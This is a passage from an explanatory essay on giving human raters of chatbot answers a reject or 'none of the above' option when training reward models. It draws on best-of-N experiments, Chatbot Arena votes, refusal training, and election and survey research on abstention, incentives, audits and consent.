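where $F(x,y)$ is the share of the generator's answers to that prompt that are no better than $y$, and $c(x)$ is an arbitrary constant for the prompt. With N set to 4, an answer at the 90th percentile scores 0.32 below the very best. That holds whether the generator's answers are mostly excellent or all useless, since the score records only an answer's rank among its rivals. Real networks do somewhat better than this.

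### Stopping best-of-N when an answer is good enough

Rho and Lee tested their method on film reviews. They trained a 270-million-parameter language model on positive reviews, then gave it the openings of negative ones to continue. It generated two continuations for each of 12,000 openings. An existing sentiment model scored these from −1 to 1, and any score above zero counted as acceptable.

The raters were simulated too. For each pair, the researchers gave "none" a score of zero, added Gumbel noise to all three scores and recorded the highest-scoring option as the rater's choice. They trained the reward model on 10,000 of these labels and kept 2,000 for evaluation.

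They then used the reward model for best-of-N selection and counted false acceptances, in which the selected answer scored above zero but was unacceptable. False acceptances rose from 104 with one answer per prompt to 210 with 32, even though the average quality of the selected answers also rose.

Both can happen because generating extra answers helps on easy prompts, but on hard ones it creates more chances for a flawed reward model to approve a bad one. Suppose only 1% of the answers to a prompt are acceptable, and the reward model approves all of those and 2% of the rest. A system that generates one answer and sends it only if the reward model approves has a 2% chance of sending a bad one. If it generates up to 32 answers and sends the first one approved, the chance is 41%. About two thirds of the approved answers are bad regardless of how many it generates.

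The proposed solution is to generate answers in batches and raise the cut-off as their number grows. Rho and Lee first looked for hard prompts by generating 150 answers to each of 500 openings. Their statistical test in effect counted a prompt as hard if the reward model approved no more than one of the 150. They pooled the scores from these prompts and chose the cut-off $\tau_N$ for N answers to satisfy

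$$F(\tau_N)^N = F(0),$$

where $F(\tau)$ is the share of pooled scores at or below $\tau$. This keeps the chance that any of N answers passes equal to the chance that a single answer scores above zero. If 0.5% of the pooled scores are above zero, for example, only one in about 6,400 should exceed the cut-off for 32 answers. The actual cut-offs were 0.60 for 16 answers and 0.75 for 32.

The system generates 16 answers and returns the best if it scores above 0.60. Otherwise, it generates 16 more and returns the best of all 32 if it scores above 0.75. If that also fails, the system can decline to answer. False acceptances fell by 70%, to 63.

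The same results show how many good answers this costs. The table assumes that the system withholds anything below the cut-off:

| Rule | Bad answers sent | Good answers sent | Good answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always send the best of 32 | 387 | 1,613 | 0 |
| Send the best of 32 if it scores above 0 | 210 | 1,539 | 74 |
| Two batches of 16 with raised cut-offs | 63 | 1,053 | 548 |

The first row follows from Rho and Lee's counts, which add up to 2,000 cases although their text mentions 1,000 prompts. Compared with no cut-off, a cut-off of zero blocks 177 bad answers and withholds 74 good ones. Raising the cut-offs blocks another 147 bad answers but withholds another 486 good ones. Rho and Lee call the quality loss negligible because the average true score fell only from 0.486 to 0.466. That average does not account for users who get no answer when the system had a good one, and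 the share of good answers that pass the cut-off fell from 95% to 66%.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on what happens when an answer is withheld. If a person takes over, as Rho and Lee propose for customer service, the main drawback is the extra time that person spends. If nobody does, the user would lose about three good answers for each additional bad one blocked.

With the cut-off left at zero, the batches instead reduced the average time per prompt from 7.98 seconds to 6.16, because the system often stopped after the first 16 answers. It made 225 false acceptances, about as many as the ordinary best of 32.

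### What the experiment could not test

The simulated raters followed the reward model's assumptions exactly. The noise was independent for every answer, so independence of irrelevant alternatives held by construction, even for near-copies. Rho and Lee call the assumption a tolerable approximation for their setting, but say that closely related answers would require a different model. The consumer experiments suggest that the assumption may fail with real people, because the option to reject may take choices disproportionately from one answer.

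The noise was also large compared with the differences in quality. Under these settings, raters would reject two of the worst possible answers only 58% of the time and two of the best possible answers 16% of the time. Encouragingly, the reward model still learned a useful cut-off. But human raters may share a bias toward confident or well-formatted answers, and collecting more labels does not average out a shared bias.

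The experiment used the same acceptance threshold for every prompt, a sentiment score of zero, so it did not test whether the model can learn that some prompts require better answers than others. The method for setting the cut-offs uses the reward model to identify hard prompts, so it misses any prompt on which the reward model wrongly scores many bad answers as acceptable.

Most importantly, Rho and Lee did not train a second reward model on forced choices. Their "standard best-of-N" uses the same reward model as their method, so the fall from 210 false acceptances to 63 comes from the stopping rule and cut-offs, not from the reject option. A forced-choice model trained on the same reviews might have done nearly as well if the developer had used a few hundred accept-or-reject labels to pick its cut-off. Positive sentiment means much the same after any opening, so one cut-off could have worked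 for every opening.

### Evidence from votes, videos and added thresholds

No published study appears to have trained reward models on the same human-judged pairs with and without a reject option, but several experiments address part of the question.

The formula itself can fit human votes. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, used it earlier than Rho and Lee, on up to 1.5 million votes from Chatbot Arena. They trained a language model to read a prompt and predict a score for each of 130 chatbots. They imagined a "bad" chatbot with a score of zero, so the probability that voters call chatbots A and B both bad is

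$$P(\text{both bad}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{a}+e^{b}},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the chatbots' scores for that prompt. An extra parameter handles ordinary ties, and without it the model is the same as Rho and Lee's.

Because zero has a meaning, Frick and colleagues can estimate how reliably a chatbot meets voters' minimum standard, as well as which chatbot is better. They found that OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and o1 were about equally reliable at writing suspenseful horror stories but differed at arithmetic. In January 2025 they used their model's predictions to send each prompt to the most suitable of 34 chatbots. Their best system scored 1,389 on the site's ranking, 25 points above the strongest single chatbot. They did not test how much of this lead came from the "both are bad" votes. Their model scores chatbots before they answer, so it cannot be used to judge whether a particular answer is acceptable.

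Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, add acceptability labels to a model that estimates both an answer's average score $r$ and how much people disagree about it, $s$. They label each answer against a low threshold and a high one, because a single threshold at zero would not be enough to determine both values. With that single threshold, the chance that a person accepts the answer depends on $r/s$, so doubling both $r$ and $s$ leaves it unchanged. Comparisons between answers have the same problem.

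Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and 84% of people value an answer above 0 and 50% value it above 1. The 50% figure implies $r = 1$, and the 84% figure then implies $s = 1$. If the shares for another answer are 60% and 40%, $r$ is 0.5 and $s$ is about 2, so people value that answer less on average and disagree about it more.

On four datasets of human preferences, including HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, the method beat models trained without the threshold labels, both at predicting preferences and at improving a chatbot. This is evidence that labels of absolute quality can also help a reward model rank answers. But the threshold labels came from other reward models or AI judges, so some of the improvement may have come from what those models had already learned. The thresholds were also set at fixed percentiles of the scores, so an answer below the low threshold was among the worst in the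 dataset, but not necessarily unfit to send.

AI judges may also use a reject option too rarely. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave four models selection problems with a "none of the above" choice. None of them chose it when a valid option existed. When no option was valid, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and an open model from OpenAI chose it 56 to 61% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it only 3% of the time. If judges like these labelled training data, the data would contain too few rejections, and the reward model would score bad answers too high.

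In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) had people mark 250,000 generated videos as pass or fail on qualities such as physical plausibility. They built training pairs by treating every pass as better than every fail, and they also recorded pairs of passing videos as ties. They did not do the same for pairs of failed videos because, they argue, two failed videos may not be equally bad, so calling them tied would make the reward model less accurate. This is a reason to drop rejected pairs rather than record them as ties, but it is not a reason to avoid an outside option, which lowers both scores without treating the answers as equal.

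Their pairs also show that a Bradley–Terry model can learn about absolute quality without a "none" score. The pairs often matched a video that passed on one prompt with a video that failed on another. Adding a constant to the scores for just one prompt would then change the loss, so only a single constant for the whole dataset remains arbitrary, and the developer can set it by choosing one cut-off. This works because the raters first judged each video on its own. Five annotators agreed on 77% of these single judgements and on 55% of comparisons between two videos.

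Ties did little harm in *RENEW* (2026), which trains models to predict what happens next in simple puzzle games. Leaving out tied pairs or giving each side half a win made little consistent difference across three games. But two predictions tied only if they had exactly the same measured error, so a tie meant they were equally accurate.

### After a rejection: try again, write an answer or decline

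When voters reject every candidate in an election, they may get a new set. Similarly, when every answer is rejected, a developer can have the chatbot generate more, either while collecting labels or while serving users. This is cheap, and it works if the chatbot can sometimes answer the prompt well. If 5% of its answers are acceptable, 32 attempts have an 81% chance of including at least one. If only 0.1% are, the chance is 3%, and any answer the reward model approves was probably approved by mistake. It therefore makes sense to limit the number of reruns, as Colombia does in its elections, although a chatbot can stop without an approved answer, whereas Colombia's final round must produce a winner.

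In a labelling project, new answers also produce new comparisons. A rater who rejects two answers and accepts a third has shown that the third is better than both. The developer should also keep the original rejection, because data containing only the successful attempt would make the chatbot appear better at that kind of prompt than it is.

The second response is to ask a person to edit or write an answer. BlenderBot 3, an earlier chatbot from Meta, asked its users to suggest better replies. This takes longer than clicking a button, but it can supply an acceptable answer to a prompt the chatbot cannot handle. It also fits Rho and Lee's advice to retrain a chatbot on good examples when raters reject most of its answers.

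The new answer is also useful for the reward model, because pairing it with a rejected answer gives a comparison between an acceptable answer and an unacceptable one. But the reward model may learn to recognise human writing instead of correct content. Editing a rejected answer reduces this risk, because the two answers then differ mainly in the correction.

The third approach is to include a refusal, such as "I don't have enough information", among the candidate answers. *Rejection Improves Reliability* (2024) sorts a model's answers into correct answers, refusals and wrong answers. It generates several answers to each question to estimate whether the model can answer it, and chooses training pairs based on that estimate. If none of the generated answers is a refusal, it adds one of 50 prepared refusals.

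*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. The researchers asked four language models 100 questions, each with six different sets of legal passages. Three sets contained the passage needed to answer, and three did not. When the passage was missing, a response that declined to answer ranked above any that attempted to. Pairing the four models' responses for each question and passage set gave 3,600 comparisons, of which the researchers kept 1,220 after discarding ties.

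Discarding ties excluded the cases where the models most needed correcting. When the passage was missing and all four models attempted an answer, every pair was a tie, so the question contributed nothing. Inserting a prepared refusal, as the 2024 study did, would have produced four useful pairs for each such question.

Refusals also tend to be short, so a reward model can learn to prefer short answers instead of learning when to decline. Franzone and colleagues found that balancing the lengths of preferred and rejected answers substantially improved results on their legal test. Their best combination of training data raised accuracy by up to 25.6 percentage points. AI judges provided all the labels. When the researchers rebuilt the pairs with three other judges, 92% kept the same winner and 1.2% reversed.

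An answer that declines can do much of the work of the outside option without a new formula. In a forced choice between answer $y$ and a refusal, the Bradley–Terry model gives

$$P(y \succ \text{refusal}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_y-r_{\text{refusal}})}}.$$

The labels determine the difference $r_y - r_{\text{refusal}}$ because the arbitrary constant for the prompt cancels. The system can send $y$ if $y$ scores higher than a refusal of the same prompt. Unlike a "none" button, the refusal is also a response the chatbot can learn to write.

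But a rater can prefer an answer to a refusal without finding it good enough. For example, a rater might prefer a clumsy poem to no poem and still think that no user should receive it. The two standards are closer for a question about a drug dose, because a wrong answer can be worse than none. Developers can include refusals among the candidates to learn when the chatbot should decline, but they still need the reject option to learn which answers meet a written standard.

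## Why voters reject candidates and why raters reject answers

A reward model with an outside option lowers the score of every answer a rater rejects. This is correct only if the rater rejected the answers because they were bad. Voters also choose "none" because they don't know the candidates or because they want someone who isn't on the ballot. How much raters share these motives depends on what they stand to gain or lose.

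### Voters, Arena visitors and paid raters

| | Voter | Arena visitor | Paid rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who lives with the result | The voter and everyone else in the area | The visitor, who wanted an answer to their own prompt | Mostly the chatbot's later users |
| Payment | None | Free use of the chatbots | Wages or a fee per item |
| Who can see the choice | Nobody, if the ballot is secret | The company, which can link votes to a network address | The employer, who may check any label |
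| Other ways out | Stay at home or spoil the ballot | Close the page | Skip the item, if the form and the pay allow it |
| What a rejection brings about | Nothing in India and Nevada, possibly a rerun in Colombia | A small change in the ranking | A deleted pair, a tie or lower scores, as the developer decides |

One ballot almost never decides an election, so a voter loses little by using it to make a point. A rater's label can have more effect, since a single rejection removes a pair from HelpSteer3, but the rater gains nothing from that. Protest should therefore be rarer among raters, though they may still want to make a point. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people changed their labels when they believed the labels would train a system. Some overrode their own judgement to teach it a norm.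 A rater who thinks chatbots should stay out of the abortion debate might likewise reject two careful answers about it, and the reward model would then score both as bad.

Like voters, Arena's visitors are unpaid and can leave whenever they like. They also wrote the prompt, so they know what they needed, which a paid rater often has to guess. They can therefore judge well whether an answer is acceptable to them, but each visitor applies their own standard, and those standards seem to have risen over time.

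### Are Nevada's "none" voters unhappy or uninformed?

*Unhappy, Uninformed, or Uninterested?* (Damore, Waters and Bowler, 2011) examines votes for "none" in Nevada's elections from the mid-1970s to 2010. If people choose "none" because they know too little, its share should be highest in obscure races, whereas protest votes should raise its share in prominent races for powerful offices.

Summarising the results in the Las Vegas Sun's *Other views*, Damore wrote that both patterns appeared, but lack of information explained more of the "none" vote. "None" did better in primaries and nonpartisan races, where voters can't use party labels to tell the candidates apart. It also rose with roll-off, when people vote in some races but leave others on the same ballot blank. Prominent, powerful offices attracted extra "none" votes, but this protest effect was only about 1.3% after adjusting for other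 factors.

"Uninterested" doesn't describe voters who choose "none of the above" very well, because they registered, turned up and filled in the ballot. In Damore's summary, they accept the democratic process but are uneasy about choosing a candidate.

The study used vote totals for each race, so it can't show what any individual was thinking. A nonpartisan race might attract many "none" votes because voters haven't heard of the candidates or because the candidates are weak. Damore has also described the motive differently. In 2016 the Las Vegas Review-Journal paraphrased him as saying that research showed people vote "none" in protest rather than because the candidates are unfamiliar. The 2012 summary deserves more weight because it describes the study's findings in detail.

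Some voters probably do choose "none" because of the candidates themselves. Damore mentions earlier work by Weinberg, Linderman and Kawar, who found that candidates did poorly in the general election if their primary had drawn many "none" votes.

Nevada's single line therefore mixes uninformed voters with unhappy ones, much as a combined "both bad or cannot judge" button does with raters.

### Voting for nobody to avoid doing harm

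Someone who knows nothing about the candidates may have a public-spirited reason not to choose one. *The case for nil votes* (Ambrus, Greiner and Sastro, 2017) tested this in a Sydney laboratory. Groups of six people voted for A or B, one of which was correct. Each member received $15 if the correct option won and $5 if it lost. Three members got a hint that was right 90% of the time, and the other three got none. Voting cost 20 cents. Abstaining was free in some sessions and cost $5 in others. Some ballots also listed a nil vote, which counted for neither side.

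Nobody had a reason to dislike A or B, so the experiment isolates the motive of avoiding harm. If only the three informed members vote, and all follow their hints, the correct option wins 97% of the time. This falls to 92% with one added random voter and 86% with three random voters. Since the informed members usually back the correct option, a random vote is more likely to make a correct result wrong than the reverse. Economists call this the swing voter's curse.

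The 138 uninformed participants behaved as follows:

| Choice | Voluntary, no nil vote | Voluntary, nil vote | Compulsory, no nil vote | Compulsory, nil vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 55% | 33% | 86% | 58% |
| Abstained | 45% | 45% | 0% | 3% |
| Nil vote | not available | 21% | not available | 39% |
| Spoiled ballot | 0% | 0% | 14% | 0% |

Under compulsory voting, the nil vote cut guessing by a statistically significant 28 points. If informed members follow their hints and the rest guess at the rates in the table, this drop in guessing raises the chance of a correct result from about 88% to 91%. Under voluntary voting, the drop was significant in one statistical test but not in another, and each group had only 33 to 36 uninformed people. When voting was compulsory and the ballot had no nil vote, five people spoiled their ballots. Four left them blank and one wrote in a nil vote.

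No informed participant cast a nil vote. This is encouraging for a "cannot judge" button because it suggests that raters who can judge would still do so. However, these participants had $10 at stake in the result, and raters usually have no comparable incentive.

When they could have cast a nil vote, 58% of uninformed people still guessed. Ambrus and colleagues attribute this to a sense of duty. They estimate that 45% of people feel they have done their duty only if they vote for a candidate, while 14% feel no such pressure. The other 41% are comfortable with a nil vote but not with a spoiled ballot, and some of them also dislike abstaining. The paper acknowledges that some of the guessing may simply happen because people like to back a winner. Raters could feel more pressure to choose than voters do, because they are paid to choose. Instructions should therefore state that "cannot judge"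 is a proper answer.

### Does the option remove guesses or excuse laziness?

Survey researchers have argued for decades about whether to offer a "don't know" option. In *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (2002), Krosnick and colleagues used nine experiments in three household surveys to argue that the option encourages satisficing, or settling for an easy answer instead of working out one's opinion. People with the least education and people who answered in secret were most likely to choose it. The option reduced the number of usable answers without improving their quality, and many survey organisations stopped offering it.

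Secrecy, which protected honest refusals in India, can therefore protect lazy ones too.

Elkjær and Wlezien, in *Estimating public opinion from surveys* (2024), repeated the test online with 4,810 Americans and eight policy questions. Everyone could skip a question, but only half of the participants saw a "don't know" option. Those who saw it gave no opinion 15% of the time. The others skipped 10 of 19,240 questions, or 0.05%. A developer therefore can't assume that raters will use a skip button as often as they would use a visible "cannot judge" or "reject both" option.

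Some of the extra answers in the group without "don't know" looked like guesses. On the estate tax, people who knew little about politics split almost evenly when they had to answer. When they could say "don't know", only 39% of those who gave an opinion wanted to keep the tax. The opinions of well-informed people barely changed, although about 10% of their answers also became "don't know". The option therefore removes guesses from people who have no opinion, but it also lets some people who have one avoid the effort of giving it.

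The evidence for guessing is mixed. On three of the eight questions, poorly informed people did not shift as they would if they were guessing. Averaged over all questions and people, the option changed opinion by only about 1 point, which was not significant.

### How firm are raters' preferences?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that labelling projects have the same problem. People must give an answer even when they have no preference, and nothing in the data distinguishes those answers from real preferences.

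In PRISM, a dataset of ratings for chatbot conversations, one person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" three times, scoring it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The answer could seem balanced on one day and evasive on another. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They judged that the person had no real preference in 57% of these cases and had made one up on the spot in 32%. These percentages come from cases selected for inconsistency, so they are not estimates for labels in general. Among all closely matching exchanges that the same person rated more than once, scores differed by at least 15 points 20% of the time.

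A reject option would not have helped with the prompt "Hello", since the reply was fine. The rater needed a way to say there was little to judge.

Ghafouri and colleagues also examined PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a prompt is. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. Their consistency doesn't show that they were better judges, since a person who scores nearly everything 100 is also consistent. It is still unknown whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

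People may not remember what they chose. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), researchers swapped raters' stated preferences, and the raters did not notice. Reward models trained on such unstable labels showed no visible change on the usual tests.

Instructions can make preferences more uniform, but they also change what people prefer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had people compare routes taken by a vehicle in a simple grid game. One route might have collected more points so far, while the other showed better decisions, such as heading straight for a valuable goal. The researchers taught ten people to judge by points, ten to judge by decisions and ten neither rule. Both trained groups moved significantly towards the rule they had learned. Rewording the question also had an effect, but only in some settings. When people had to apply their training to a different game, only the points rule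 carried over, possibly because learning the harder decision rule had tired people out.

This is encouraging for a developer who wants raters to share one acceptance threshold. The experiment used games rather than chatbot answers and excluded pairs marked "can't tell", so it did not test a reject option. But if a sentence in the instructions can change which route people prefer, it can probably also change what they call acceptable. A developer who rewrites the guidelines halfway through a project should assume that rejections from before and after the change have different zero points.

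### Careless votes, pay and audits

Visitors to Arena vote without instructions or oversight. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, simulated careless voting using 55,000 Arena votes. When they replaced 10% of the votes with random ones, two of the three models they followed moved five places in the ranking, one up and one down. Nobody knows what share of real votes is careless. Disagreement among voters is a poor guide to that share, because four committed computer science students also disagreed widely when rating answers to open-ended questions.

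Paid work brings its own temptations. Suppose a project pays $1 per pair, a careful comparison takes three minutes, and a glance and a click take 30 seconds. Care earns $20 an hour and carelessness earns $120. Removing the reject option would not solve this, because a careless rater can click "A is better" just as fast. The two kinds of carelessness do different damage, though. Take a pair with true scores of 1 and 0:

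| Careless labels | Estimated scores | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| 10% reject both | 0.58 and −0.42 | 1 |
| 10% pick at random in a forced choice | No fixed level | 0.89 |

When raters carelessly choose "none of the above", the gap between the answers stays the same but both look worse than they are, so an answer right at the threshold seems unacceptable. Careless choices between the answers make their order less clear. Careless rejections are therefore a bigger problem for a developer who wants a cut-off than for one who only wants a ranking.

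Penalties for not choosing increase guessing. In the Sydney experiment, the $5 charge for abstaining raised guessing among uninformed people from 55% to 86% when no nil vote was available, and from 33% to 58% when one was. Not paying raters for skipped items in a labelling project is a similar penalty and will probably lead to some of the same guessing.

Audits can also suppress honest rejections. Suppose 50% of raters prefer A, 20% prefer B and 30% would reject both. If the employer checks each rater against a randomly chosen colleague, rejecting both will match 30% of the time and picking A will match 50%, so a rater who thinks both answers are bad does better by picking A. If 60% would reject both, raters who prefer one answer do better by rejecting both. Checking for agreement exaggerates whichever verdict is already most common. A fairer audit would mix in pairs that the developer has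 already judged, some with two unacceptable answers and some with at least one good one, to identify raters who reject too often or too rarely.

Having to give a reason slows raters down, so they will probably reject less if only rejections need one, and more if only picks do. HelpSteer's guidelines avoid both problems by requiring a reason for every label. Zhao and colleagues suggest that written reasons could make careless voters think harder or abstain. But people who don't notice that their choice has been swapped might also write a plausible defence of a choice they never made. *Aligning to Illusions* recommends getting people to state their criteria before they choose.

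None of these rater studies varied pay or audits and measured how often raters rejected both answers, so the direction of each effect is a prediction based on raters' incentives. A developer could test these predictions cheaply by giving the same pairs to groups of raters working under different pay or audit rules.

### When the argument from consent applies to raters

Defenders of a reject option in elections argue that choosing a candidate counts as consent only if voters could have rejected every candidate. Whether this argument extends to raters depends on what their labels are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that raters can play. It does not discuss reject options, but each role has implications for them.

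#### Extending the designers' judgement

In this role, raters try to answer as the designers would in cases the designers have no time to judge. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, whose researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. The researchers also screened rater applicants for agreement with their own labels, with a soft cut-off at 75% agreement on one test.

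If a rater rejects two answers that the designers consider fine, the designers can overrule the rater. A reject option therefore only helps them estimate where they would probably have rejected every answer themselves. Leaving it out may be poor engineering, but it doesn't deprive raters of anything, because they were never giving or withholding consent.

#### Supplying evidence

Raters can instead act as witnesses who may know something about the facts, such as whether a drug dose is correct, or about what a community thinks, such as whether it finds a joke offensive. Coyne puts Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant in this category, because the company let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter workers by agreement.

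A pharmacist who must choose between two answers with wrong doses cannot report that both are dangerous. The developer has a strong reason to fix this, because it makes the data less accurate, but a separate question about each dose would work as well as a reject option. The reject option is therefore still a way to measure the answers, though a more important one in this case.

How a developer should use the rejections depends on the kind of evidence they provide. A majority verdict may be enough for a factual question, but Coyne recommends keeping the percentages for a question about community standards. If 40% of a representative group reject both jokes, a majority vote would hide their objection, which is what the developer wanted to measure.

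#### Exercising authority

Raters could also have the power to decide how a system behaves, even where its designers disagree. Coyne compares such a group to a "mini-legislature" and says it must be a random or representative sample of the population, and that the designers must agree to be bound by its decisions. Coyne recommends this role for political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer.

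Suppose a panel with this authority must pick between two answers that both name a winner. The designers have already settled the disputed question of whether to take a stance by leaving out a refusal. The panel's pick shows which wording it prefers, and the company could not honestly present it as public approval for taking a stance. The argument from consent does apply here, and the panel has a right to reject both answers.

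The option would also have to be binding. If the panel rejects both answers and the company uses the more popular one anyway, the panel is in the same position as voters in India. A "none" result could, for example, require the chatbot to decline to answer until the designers return with new answers. As in an election, the group would hold the right to reject, so one member's rejection would count as one vote, not a veto.

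A panel can probably have real authority over a choice between two answers that designers have permitted, since legitimate bodies often choose from options that somebody else wrote. The designers would remain responsible for those options, however. Coyne warns that companies that advertise independent judgement while keeping control may appear to have passed on responsibility that is still theirs. They could give that impression more easily if the panel could not reject both answers.

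#### Who has this authority now?

Ordinary paid raters rarely meet either condition. Selecting raters who agree with the designers makes the group less representative, and companies seldom promise to follow raters' judgments. Raters are entitled to skip material that distresses them, as Sparrow's raters could, but skipping is a way of abstaining rather than rejecting the answers.

Arena's visitors are unpaid and independent of the designers, as voters are, but they are not an electorate, because they are self-selected and no developer has to act on their votes. Their "both are bad" votes are evidence about what keen chatbot users will accept.

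Coyne recommends separate labelling processes for different qualities, because the same group of raters may need to play different roles. Designers could overrule raters who reject an answer over its tone, but they should investigate a rejection over a drug dose. If they had handed a political question to a representative panel, they would have to accept the panel's rejection.
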